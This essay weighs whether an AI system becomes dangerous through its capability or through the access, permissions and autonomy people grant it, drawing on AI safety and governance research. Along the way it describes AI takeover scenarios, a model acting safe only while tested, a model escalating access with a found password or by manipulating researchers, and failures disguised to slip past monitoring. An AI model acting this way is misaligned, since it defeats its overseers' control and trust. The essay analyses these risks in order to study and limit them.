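# Whether an AI system becomes dangerous through its capability or through the power it is given

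## Two ways an AI system can become dangerous

An artificial intelligence (AI) system needs both the ability to do serious harm and some means of acting on the world before it can do any. AI safety researchers disagree about which of these determines when a system becomes so dangerous that one failure could do irreversible damage. Some think it is the system's capability, while others think it is the power people have given it, such as network connections, money, authority and the freedom to act without asking.

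Two imaginary systems show why the question is hard. A company trains a model that outperforms leading scientists and programmers, and runs it on a machine with no network connection, where six researchers type questions and read the answers. An electricity company installs a mediocre model, prone to mistakes that an experienced engineer would catch, and lets it run a national grid with no engineer on duty. The first model is far more capable, but the grid model's next mistake could cut power to hospitals.

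*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) assesses 40 published scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Critical infrastructure was a recurring setting, and one scenario involved large-scale power cuts. According to the playbook, malfunctions in critical infrastructure do more damage than elsewhere, though they are not necessarily more likely. Because these systems are complex and leave little time to respond, one failure can set off others before anyone steps in.

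The laboratory model is less isolated than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a text-only system has indirect influence once people rely on its recommendations. If the six researchers run the code it writes or build what it designs, its answers affect the world through them.

Stix and colleagues describe two routes to a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong with it. In the first route, people create the vulnerability. They may misjudge a system and put it in charge of something vital, accept more risk for more usefulness, or hurry to keep up with a competitor. In the second, the system creates it, for instance by exploiting a security flaw to reach resources that nobody meant it to have. Much of the argument over capability and granted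 power is about how seriously to take the second route, and how capable a system must be before it becomes possible.

### The terms of the argument

The critical regime is the range of conditions in which an AI system's failure could cause harm that people cannot reverse. A grid controller is outside this regime if engineers could restore power by morning after a failure. It would be inside if a failure could wreck the equipment needed for a restart and leave a country without power long enough that its society never recovered. Stix and colleagues distinguish events that people can still contain, perhaps with heavy losses, from permanent ones such as human extinction. The dispute is mainly about permanent harm, though much of the evidence comes from smaller failures.

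Capability is what a system could do if it had the necessary access. For example, a model that has learned to browse the web keeps that capability on a machine without an internet connection. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives this example and distinguishes capability in this broad sense from what a system can do in its present situation.

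Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. Without an email account, for example, a model may be able to write a persuasive letter but have no way to send it. Some affordances lead to others. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system that can create cloud-computing accounts and manage their credentials could use them to give itself more computing resources or a higher level of access.

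Permissions are what people have authorised a system to do with its affordances. A system that can open a social media site may be permitted to read posts there but not to publish any. Another may be permitted to publish but unable to reach the site. Capability does not imply permission either. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, gives the example of a machine that can administer medication but has no authority to do so in a clinic until somebody grants it. A permission may be set by a software lock or only by an instruction. The difference matters a good deal with a capable system, because a system that has only been told not to publish can still use the "publish" button.

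Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving its steps. In *ARC*, the bottom of the scale is a robot under remote control, which can do harm only when its human operator does. A robot higher up the scale can make errors of judgement for a long time with nobody watching. The people who build a system choose how much autonomy it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with five versions of one research assistant, which have the same underlying abilities and receive the same question about the economic impact of generative AI. Only the user's part in the work changes. But *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that a system gains autonomy only when outside direction becomes weaker or less frequent.

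Some governance proposals turn these distinctions into a procedure. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that an organisation first rate what an AI agent can do and then decide how much autonomy to allow it. The rating informs the decision but does not determine it, so a very capable agent may still need a person's approval.

Granted power is the affordances, permissions and autonomy that people have deliberately given a system. The grid model's granted power consists of its connection to the switches, its permission to use them and its freedom to do so without an engineer's approval. If the same model used a stolen password to get into a neighbouring country's grid, that access would not be part of its granted power.

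A system's propensity is its tendency to do some of the things it can do rather than others. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, usually refused to write harmful material. Users who "jailbroke" it, by wording their requests to get around the refusals, found that it could write such material. Sharkey and colleagues see this as a case of a system that has a capability but lacks the propensity to use it. People who rely on such a system depend on its refusals holding.

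### The first critical try

As long as a system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, people can misjudge its propensities without catastrophic results. That changes once the system has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. A system that controlled most of the world's automated weapons, and that no remaining force could stop, would have this advantage. A group of AI systems could also have it, whether its members coordinated or simply acted at around the same time.

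The "first critical try" is the first time an AI could succeed at a takeover, so people are safe only if it chooses not to attempt one. The "try" is the developers' attempt to build a system that chooses well, not the AI's attempt at a takeover. Before this point, people are safe because any takeover attempt would fail. People may not notice when this changes, because the odds of a successful takeover may rise gradually from one model to the next, with no obvious threshold.

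Engineers make bridges safer partly by learning why earlier ones fell. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that this way of learning from failure does not carry over to AI systems that seek power. The harm from a fallen bridge does not spread, but an AI system working to gain and keep power would be more like an engineered virus that had escaped from a laboratory, which becomes harder to contain as it spreads.

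In a later essay, Carlsmith calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system only in situations where bad behaviour would be survivable, but they need its good behaviour to carry over to situations where a takeover is a real option. They cannot check this by giving the system that option, because if it took over, they would have no second attempt.

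The problem is not hopeless, because people often get hard things right the first time. Carlsmith mentions the moon landing, and also the confidence one can have that a close friend would not commit murder, even though the friend has never had a safe opportunity. This is possible because people have experience in settings that resemble the dangerous one but where mistakes do less harm. So we can infer little about the chance of failure from the fact that a first critical try must succeed. That chance depends mainly on whether developers can find lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to learn from.

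One reason to doubt it is that evaluators may be unable to tell whether a system did a complicated job honestly, and may not understand how it works inside. Some of the situations that matter can't be staged in advance, such as one in which the system has become much more intelligent. The most awkward difficulty is that a system that wanted power and recognised a test would have a motive to behave well until the test was over. A rocket, as Carlsmith notes, never tries to appear safer than it is. However, developers can run an AI through far more safe situations than anyone could arrange for a human being. Success at the first critical try would also be some evidence that the method works, which would help with later, more powerful systems.

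The expectation that developers must get alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) right the first time has been waning, according to Transformer's article *No, alignment isn't solved*. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in the article that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because no new model will acquire a decisive strategic advantage. His reasons are that new models need too much capital, that they improve slowly during training, and that progress has been smooth. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, likewise told Transformer that safeguards can evolve along with the models. But he described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", since the models were not yet really superhuman. Learning from failure has worked with systems that were too weak to take over, so it is unclear how well those lessons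 will hold for a system that could.

### Why the answer matters

If the danger depends on the power a system is given, developers can delay the first critical try even while capability rises. They can withhold access from a new model, study it for as long as they like, and then add affordances a few at a time. Sharkey and colleagues propose a similar sequence for new systems, in which trusted evaluators get access first and the public last, with an audit before each stage. The six researchers studying their isolated model would then be doing the most useful safety work available. They would have a study window, when systems are capable enough for us to learn about dangerous AI from them but can't yet cause irreversible harm. This window would last until people chose to give the systems more power.

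If capability determines the danger, that kind of study ends at some level of capability, no matter what the developers have withheld. An example from Carlsmith shows how this could happen. An employer hires a contractor he does not fully trust, pays him for his work, and gives him no access to the company's bank account. This precaution works as long as the contractor cannot break into the account. If he were a better hacker, it might fail, and the employer might never know.

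Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to testing AI. When a system's capability grows faster than the controls on it, it can be tested safely in fewer situations, and in the extreme case in none. A system might be too good at manipulation for people to talk to it safely at any length, or too good at hacking to run safely behind most current computer security. The six researchers' daily question-and-answer session would itself expose them to the danger.

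The answer also affects when inspectors should examine a system. If a system becomes dangerous through the power it is given, they should inspect it when the electricity company proposes to connect it to the grid. If it becomes dangerous through its capability, they need to inspect it earlier, during training, before it has any customers. Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to watch for both. The training experiments they consider risky include making a system a thousand times larger before anybody understands similar systems at smaller scales, and giving a system root access (full administrative control) to a supercomputing cluster.

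A government that wants to act now can regulate access more easily than capability. Stix and colleagues recommend focusing on access because researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, and at what level they would become dangerous, whereas anyone can list a system's affordances and remove some of them. They acknowledge that this argument rests on convenience. They expect economic pressure to widen access over time, and they think later systems might persuade people to grant them more access or get around the restrictions on their own.

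People hold three views on what puts an AI system in the critical regime. On the granted-power view, a system enters the critical regime when people give it enough affordances, permissions and autonomy, and people can keep it out by withholding these. On the capability view, any system above some level of capability is in the critical regime, no matter how little power people have given it. On the balance view, whether a system is in the critical regime depends on how its power compares with that of everyone who could oppose it, including other AI systems.

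## Separating capability, access and opportunity

Choosing between these views requires a way to increase either a system's capability or its access while the other stays fixed. Sharkey and colleagues offer one in the framework they published in November 2023 at Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI systems. They distinguish three senses of "capability" that assume different amounts of access.

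### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

A system's absolute capabilities are what it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, which is the broad sense of capability used so far. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a trained model whose files sit unused in cold storage. The model can't answer questions, because nobody has loaded it onto a computer that could run it, but it still has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot because it would do so if loaded.

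Contextual capabilities are what a system could do with its current affordances. The model in cold storage has none. For the earlier example model without an internet connection, web browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one.

Reachable capabilities are what a system can do with its present affordances plus those it could obtain by using them. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which might have been unable to add two six-digit numbers. If it could browse the web, it could find an online calculator and get the right answer. Six-digit addition would then be outside its contextual capabilities but within its reachable ones.

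The isolated laboratory model has very large absolute capabilities but few contextual ones, because it can only answer six researchers. The grid model has modest absolute capabilities, but it can already use the ones that could cut off a hospital's power. It is harder to say how much the laboratory model could reach.

Philosophers make a similar distinction when they analyse what "can" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They separate generic abilities from specific ones. A baseball player locked out of the stadium still has the generic ability to hit home runs, but he lacks the specific ability to hit one this afternoon. Absolute capability resembles the generic kind.

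The calculator example also shows a weakness in the definition of absolute capability. "Any hypothetical set of affordances" includes a calculator, so six-digit addition was always among GPT-4's absolute capabilities, as was anything else that some tool could do, as long as GPT-4 could operate the tool. Absolute capability is therefore broader than the skill inside a model. Harding and Sharadin consider the boundary between a model and its surroundings largely a matter of convention, for instance when researchers decide whether scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts) belongs to the model.

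Measuring absolute capability is difficult too. According to Sharkey and colleagues, tests of behaviour can show that a system has a capability, but they can't conclusively show that it lacks one. If an evaluator finds no hacking skill, the system may still have that skill, and the tests may have failed to elicit it.

### Can capability and affordances vary independently?

Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capability and affordances as "orthogonal", meaning that each can increase without the other. In offline training, for example, developers collect all the training text beforehand, and the model's outputs affect almost nothing in the world. The model's absolute capabilities may grow a great deal while its contextual and reachable capabilities stay roughly constant. Later connecting the finished model to a web browser increases its affordances without changing its absolute capabilities.

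This independence follows from the definitions. Absolute capability already takes every possible set of affordances into account, so a change in the actual set can't alter it. Capability and affordances can still be correlated in practice, and Sharkey and colleagues expect them to become so at high levels of capability. Very capable systems are attractive to thieves and better at copying themselves to outside computers. Theft or self-copying would give a system affordances its developers never intended.

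Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, are more doubtful about independence. They conclude that a system's capability, generality and control are "not entirely orthogonal". By control they mean how reliably and deliberately a system acts, which they measure by how predictable its path through an environment is. They argue that a system with more control over its environment gains new affordances, which can make it more capable. A more capable system may also find weaknesses in its environment and use them to gain control. Their position paper includes one toy example, and they say that the strength of these links is unclear.

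Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Burden and Hernández-Orallo define capability by how well a system performs its tasks, which extra tools can improve. For Sharkey and colleagues, the same tools only turn an absolute capability into a contextual one. But access can still increase capability in one way under their framework. They count a system's prompt (the text it is working from) as part of the system, and they note that a model can pick up new hacking skills from the documentation of hacking software. A web browser could supply that documentation, so a system with internet access might gain absolute capabilities that it would not have gained offline.

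The word "affordance" also causes confusion. It comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who described places by what they allow an animal to perceive and do. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) quotes a later definition by Anthony Chemero, in which affordances are relations between an organism's abilities and features of its environment. A staircase affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby. Under this definition, nobody could hold a system's affordances fixed while changing its capability. Sharkey and colleagues use the word for the resources and opportunities themselves, and Stix and colleagues later adopted their definition. In that sense, an internet connection is the same affordance for a weak model as for a strong one.

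### Reach as a repeated step

GPT-4 needed only one step to get from a browser to a calculator. Other affordances may be several steps away, and there is a simple procedure for finding them all:

1. Start with the affordances that people have granted.
2. Add everything the system could obtain by using the affordances on the list.
3. Repeat the previous step until it adds nothing new.

In symbols, let A₀ be the granted affordances and c the system's capability. Let G(A, c) be whatever a system of capability c could gain by using the affordances A. Each round then gives

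Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ G(Aᵢ, c),

where ∪ means "together with". The list at which this process stops is the system's reach, and its reachable capabilities are what it can do with everything on that list.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses the same construction to model AI systems assembled from many components. In its example, a travel assistant can at first only interpret a request and look up the customer's profile. Interpreting the request allows it to search for flights and hotels and to check visa rules. The search results and the profile together allow it to find the best price, which leads to bookings, then to insurance and an itinerary, and finally to a discounted package. After five rounds, the assistant has twelve abilities. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians worked it out in the 1970s, and computer security researchers have long studied how attackers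 combine small privileges into large ones.

Spera's rules about what leads to what are fixed, but for AI systems in general they depend on capability, because a more capable system can do more with the same affordances. Suppose a company lets each of two models read its internal documents and type commands on one office computer that has no internet connection. The weaker model finds nothing in the documents that would help it gain more access, so its first round adds nothing and its reach is exactly what the company granted.

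The stronger model could recognise a forgotten password in an old manual and use it to log in to a server. The server is connected to the internet, so the next round adds the internet, and the round after that adds an email account and rented computing power. The company granted both models the same things, but the stronger one can reach far more. The procedure doesn't determine whether the stronger model would use the password, which depends on its propensities.

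Sharkey and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system's only contact with the world is a terminal where researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small. But a sufficiently capable system might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, and its reachable capabilities could then be dangerously large. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want tighter restrictions on experiments with dangerous capabilities as systems become more capable.

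The procedure also shows why approving affordances one at a time can go wrong. Spera proves that two sets of abilities can each be safe but lead to a forbidden result when combined. A system that can only read a customer database can't leak the data, and neither can one that can only send email, but a system that can do both could leak everything. Such combinations are common in ordinary work. Of the 900 recorded tasks Spera examined from public tests of tool use, 42.6% included a step that needed several things at once.

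The procedure exaggerates reach in one respect, because it adds affordances to the list but never removes them. In reality, people change passwords, money runs out and administrators close accounts. A system might need all of its gains at once but lose some before then. Capability makes no difference for a model in cold storage. It starts with no affordances, so every round adds nothing, however capable the model would be if somebody ran it.

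### Empowerment as a measure of affordances

The procedure lists affordances but doesn't show whether a system with an email account has more influence than one with a bank account. Empowerment, a quantity from research on adaptive behaviour in animals and machines, might serve as a common unit. The introductory paper *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them an extra option.

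Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, made this idea precise. They treat the path from an agent's actions to its later observations as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent puts a sequence of actions in at one end, and a sensor reading comes out at the other. If the reading reveals a lot about which actions the agent took, then the agent has a lot of influence over what it observes. Their formula is

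E = max I(Aⁿ; S).

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading after the last one. I is the mutual information between Aⁿ and S, the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. The "max" means that the agent chooses its actions in the way that makes I as large as possible. This maximum is called the capacity of the channel.

If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. A system with eight commands that produce eight visibly different results has three bits of empowerment over a single step. It has zero bits if all eight commands produce the same error message.

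Klyubin and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that moved around a grid and sensed the rough direction of a signal. Its sensor had 16 possible readings, so its empowerment could not exceed four bits. Close to the source, the agent could get all 16 readings within four moves, so it had the full four bits. Twenty squares away, it had only about 2.8 bits, because it couldn't reach the other side of the source in four moves. Allowing longer jumps improved the agent's means of acting but not its intelligence, and raised its empowerment to four bits everywhere the researchers tested.

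This makes empowerment a reasonable measure of affordances. It depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does, so a novice and an expert at the same controls have the same empowerment. But it omits several things that matter for safety.

Empowerment does not measure whether the influence matters to anyone. Suppose one system can turn each of a thousand lamps on or off, and another controls a hospital's main power switch. The first has a thousand bits of empowerment and the second has one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It shows that an AI assistant that tries to maximise a person's empowerment can prefer controls with wide influence over irrelevant things to controls that would let the person achieve every goal they might have.

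Empowerment also excludes effects that the agent can't observe. Klyubin and colleagues defined it this way because they wanted a measure that an animal could calculate from its own senses. This makes it a poor measure of danger, since it would not count the effect of a destructive command if the system never learned the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem by counting changes in the world instead of changes in the agent's observations.

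Empowerment leaves out skill, which is the most important omission here. Because of the "max" in the formula, it describes what an ideal agent could do with the available actions. Someone at a keyboard can type any sequence of characters, including the administrator's password, so over a long enough period the empowerment of a text terminal includes whatever the right sequence would unlock. For a real system, empowerment is therefore only an upper limit on what it can do. A real system also may not know what it could do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has.

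*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) brings skill back into the measure by calculating "effective empowerment" from the actions a language model actually chooses. One test varied the affordances of a model that had to reach a target square in a small grid. Its effective empowerment was very low when fixed boxes enclosed it, higher when there was a way out, and higher still when it could push the boxes. Other tests made the puzzles harder by adding boxes or disks. Effective empowerment then fell further below its theoretical maximum, and the models' scores fell with it, which more plausibly reflects skill.

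Song and colleagues propose their measure as a stand-in for general capability, and it correlates strongly with performance. But it does not separate capability from access. It can rise because the model has improved or because somebody has given it more tools, and a regulator who saw it double would not know which had happened.

None of these measures directly tracks whether a system gains new affordances. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) comes closest with "interface empowerment", which measures an agent's influence over its own channels to the world. A system that could open new network connections would score higher than one that could only use its existing connection.

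### How much difference do repeated attempts make?

Reach describes what a system could obtain. How likely the system is to succeed also depends on opportunity, the number and kind of occasions on which it could use its capability and affordances to cause a given outcome. A company that runs ten thousand copies of a model for a year gives it far more opportunity than six researchers using it for an afternoon.

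An invented example shows how opportunity and capability combine. Suppose that a harmful outcome requires k = 3 successes in a row, such as finding a password, logging in with it and disabling an alarm. The system succeeds at each step with probability p, so one attempt works with probability p³. If it makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − p³)ⁿ.

Suppose an AI system must succeed at three independent steps in a single attempt to cause a harmful outcome. A system with a 10% chance of succeeding at each step has about a 2% chance of causing the outcome in 20 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. A more capable system, with a 50% chance at each step, has a 93% chance in 20 attempts. A weak system with many opportunities and a strong one with few can therefore both be dangerous.

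Capability matters more than opportunity in this example because the formula cubes p. For the weak system with 20 attempts, doubling the number of attempts raises the chance from about 2% to about 4%, while doubling p to 0.2 raises it to about 15%. Capability would matter even more for outcomes that need a longer chain of successes.

So far, nothing happens when an attempt fails. In practice, somebody may notice a failed login and shut the system down. Suppose that people notice each failed attempt with probability d, and that this ends the series. The chance of the harmful outcome is then

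p³ × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p³)(1 − d).

The quantity r is the chance that an attempt fails without anyone noticing, so that the system can try again.

| Success at each step (p) | Attempts allowed (n) | Nobody notices failures | People notice one failure in ten | People notice every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 93% | 58% | 12.5% |
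| 0.5 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 59% | 12.5% |

Even poor monitoring greatly reduces the weak system's chance of success. If people notice only one failure in ten, its chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts drops from 63% to 1%, because they will almost certainly catch it first. Monitoring protects much less against the strong system, which often succeeds before anyone notices a failure. If people notice every failure, either system gets only one attempt, and the outcome depends only on its capability and luck in that attempt.

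These figures depend on d staying the same as capability rises. A more capable system might also be better at making its failures look like ordinary errors. If people noticed only one failure in a hundred, even the weak system would have a 9% chance over 1,000 attempts.

They also depend on the attempts being independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. If one copy can't find the password because of a gap in its training, 1,000 copies probably can't find it either. If every attempt had the same result as the first, 1,000 attempts would be no more dangerous than one.

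### Three boundaries on one chart

The three views are easier to compare on a chart with capability along the bottom and granted affordances up the side. The laboratory model is very capable but has little access, so it sits at the lower right. The grid model sits at the upper left. Training moves a system to the right, and giving it a browser or a bank account moves it up. The views differ on where the boundary of the critical regime lies.

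On the granted-power view, the boundary of the critical regime is a horizontal line, and systems below it are outside the regime however capable they are. On the capability view, the line is vertical, so access makes no difference to whether a system is in the regime. On the balance view, the line slopes downwards from left to right, because a more capable system needs fewer affordances to overcome everyone else. This line also shifts when other people or other AI systems become more or less powerful.

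Another reason to expect a slope is that a more capable system can reach the same affordances from a smaller initial grant. Suppose irreversible harm requires certain affordances, such as control of a weapons factory. A weak system might need people to give it that control directly. A stronger system might gain it from an internet connection, and a still stronger one from an email account.

Which view is correct for the most capable systems depends on whether the sloping line reaches minimal access at the far right of the chart. If it does, the capability view is correct beyond some level of capability, because developers can't keep those systems out of the critical regime by withholding access. If the line levels off above minimal access, developers could keep any system out by giving it little enough access, as the granted-power view claims.

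Minimal access has to mean the least access that still leaves a system useful or lets people study it, such as the six researchers' daily session. No access at all would be too little, because a model in cold storage can do nothing, however capable it is.

The invented example can support either answer. Suppose that nobody notices failures and that the critical regime begins where the harmful outcome has a 50% chance. A system with 1,000 attempts enters it at p = 0.09, one with 20 attempts at p = 0.32, and one with a single attempt at p = 0.79. If a single attempt is the least access a system can have, a capable enough system can enter the regime even with minimal access. But the calculation assumes that all three steps are possible with the access the system has. If one of them needs something that no system could obtain from that starting access, that step always fails, however capable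 the system is.

The chart simplifies both axes. Affordances can't always be ranked from lower to higher, as the database and the email account showed. Capability also has many dimensions, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, and a less capable system may have abilities that a more capable one lacks. A model could be far to the right because of its mathematical ability and still be unable to do any more through a text terminal. Whether the boundary extends down to minimal access depends mainly on the skills that widen access, such as persuasion and hacking.

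## The view that granted power sets the danger

On the granted-power view, even an extremely capable AI system does not become dangerous as long as people give it little enough access. The best-known argument for something close to this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over several decades.

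The follow-up essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes the core of the argument as a long causal chain. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and several steps separate deployment from a developer creating a new capability. Narayanan gives an example in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*. A developer trains a language model, a company builds it into a code editor, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually extremely personalised software becomes common. People can slow down, add a safeguard or stop at any of these steps.

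If this view is right, the speed of capability progress matters much less than most of the debate assumes. Interest in the original essay rose in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought these new readers might have misunderstood it. They expected AI's effects to come slowly even if capability kept rising quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

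### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused people, so they replace it with two separate ideas, capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but new knowledge and tools have enabled them to alter the planet's climate. Knowledge and tools also made large organisations such as governments possible. An average engineer with a budget, a workforce and a planning permit can build a power station that a brilliant engineer stranded on an island couldn't.

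Narayanan and Kapoor split the path to a loss of control into two steps. First, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and then people lose control of them. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who worry about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) are pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they try to align systems that will be powerful anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but want to stop this from giving AI systems dangerous amounts of power.

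Their "power" is broader than granted power, because it would include control that a system gained with a stolen password. The distinction therefore shows that capability without power is not enough to make a system dangerous, but it leaves open where the power comes from. The granted-power view also requires that AI systems gain significant power only when people give it to them.

One reason to expect this is that organisations don't let a system make important decisions until it has worked reliably in less important settings. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop "as quickly as possible". If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of a factory.

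They also think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than such people at most real-world tasks, including persuasion. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much. A few practical tasks, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, also need superhuman speed, but people build narrow automatic tools to do the fast part and keep control of the rest.

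### Limits outside the system

Many predictions of superintelligence center on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would improve its own design and then use its new abilities to improve it again. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so a better design would not remove them.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect better data, which improved the driving further. But this took more than two decades, because a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only gradually. Some other knowledge requires drug trials or experiments with economic policy, and Narayanan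 and Kapoor expect societies to restrict such experiments whether a person or an AI designs them.

Institutions impose limits too. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. In medicine, malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot.

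Milton Mueller makes a related argument in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He rejects the fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad, human-like intelligence, would lead to human extinction. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarises an earlier version of his paper, which attributes the fear to three connected fallacies. The first two are that a machine could have human-like general intelligence and that it would have human-like goals and a drive to preserve itself. The third is that superior computing ability would give it unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. To take an invented example, a machine might work out the best way to run a copper mine, but other people would still own the land, drive the trucks and issue the permits.

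Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, likewise criticise writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions.

These bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that power follows automatically from intelligence. But a catastrophe would not require unlimited control. The leaders of a military coup need a few buildings and enough obedient soldiers for a few days, not control of the whole economy or even the whole army. The bottleneck argument doesn't establish how much power an AI system would need to do irreversible harm, or whether it could get that much without relying on the slowest institutions.

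### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Keeping capability from turning into power requires practical methods of control. Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI. The other is having a person approve every action, which removes much of the benefit of automation. That person may end up approving everything without thinking, or a competitor with a less safe system may win the business.

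They prefer methods between these extremes, many of which engineers already use. The principle of least privilege gives each program or employee only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and a fail-safe puts it into a safe state when it malfunctions. A cautious electricity company could let the grid model control only one region, stop it whenever the voltage left a set range, and allow only changes that engineers could undo.

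On this view, some attempts to make a model safer could backfire. Suppose a model is asked to write a persuasive email that could be for marketing or for phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. The model can't tell which from the email alone. It could judge better if it knew more about the user, for example from the user's web searches, but this would give it more access to sensitive data, which violates least privilege and gives thieves something new to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. They expect these to protect against misaligned AI as well as human criminals.

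Stix and colleagues organise the same approach around three "extrinsic" factors, which lie outside the AI system itself: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is what people use a system for and where they use it. The contexts they consider high-stakes include critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.

| Factor | Questions to ask | An invented answer for the grid model |
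|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Is this a high-stakes use? Could a failure spread to connected systems? | Running a national grid is high-stakes. A power cut would also stop water pumps and telephone networks. |
| Affordances | Does the task require this affordance? What could the system do with it, and what harm could follow? | The model needs readings from power stations and a connection to the switches. It doesn't need email. |
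| Permissions | What is the least authority that the task requires? Do the benefits of reducing human oversight justify the risks? | The model may move power between lines, but an engineer must approve any order that disconnects a region. |

For the deployment context, Stix and colleagues recommend threat modelling, which means working out in advance how harm could occur, and red teaming, which means attacking the system to find its weaknesses. If a task requires a risky affordance, the operator should keep the affordance but restrict its permissions.

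In their view, researchers still know too little about the "intrinsic" factors, capabilities and propensities, to base restrictions on them. Even definitions of loss of control differ on how capable the AI must be. Some researchers suggest that people could lose control once AI becomes more intelligent than humans, and others refer to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A regulator could not derive a capability limit from these definitions.

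Access restrictions also limit the damage from malfunctions, whatever the AI's motives. Stix and colleagues expect that systems would still malfunction occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. A model running a power grid could have good intentions and still misread a sensor and cut off a city. If it controlled only one region, the same error would do less damage.

However, Stix and colleagues also want operators to plan for systems that manipulate people into giving them more access, which makes the idea of granted power less clear. If a system tricks an engineer into giving it an administrator's password, the engineer has given the password deliberately. The granted-power view would technically still be true, because the system became dangerous when a person gave it access, but it would have got that access through its skill at manipulation.

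### Can the limits withstand a system that is trying to remove them?

Most technologies don't resist the limits on them. Electric dynamos, for example, had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way their employees worked. But an AI system might look for ways around its limits, and the granted-power view requires the limits to hold even then. The affordances a system is granted must never let it gain those it would need to cause irreversible harm, however capable it becomes.

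Some limits would hold even for a capable system. If a drug trial requires two years of observation, the system cannot finish it sooner. Other limits hold only because a person or a program denies a request. A capable system might get around these by stealing a password, dividing a forbidden purchase into many small ones, or forging an inspector's certificate, as human criminals already do. The external limits in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument include both kinds, but least privilege and most of their other controls belong to the second. They also recommend formal verification, which can prove that a program meets its specification but does not protect against attacks that the specification leaves out, such as bribing the program's administrator.

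Slow institutions can also make an attack easier. An air traffic control service that can't replace its old equipment is unlikely to give an AI system control of its towers soon, but it is also likely to be slow to repair a security flaw that an AI system has found.

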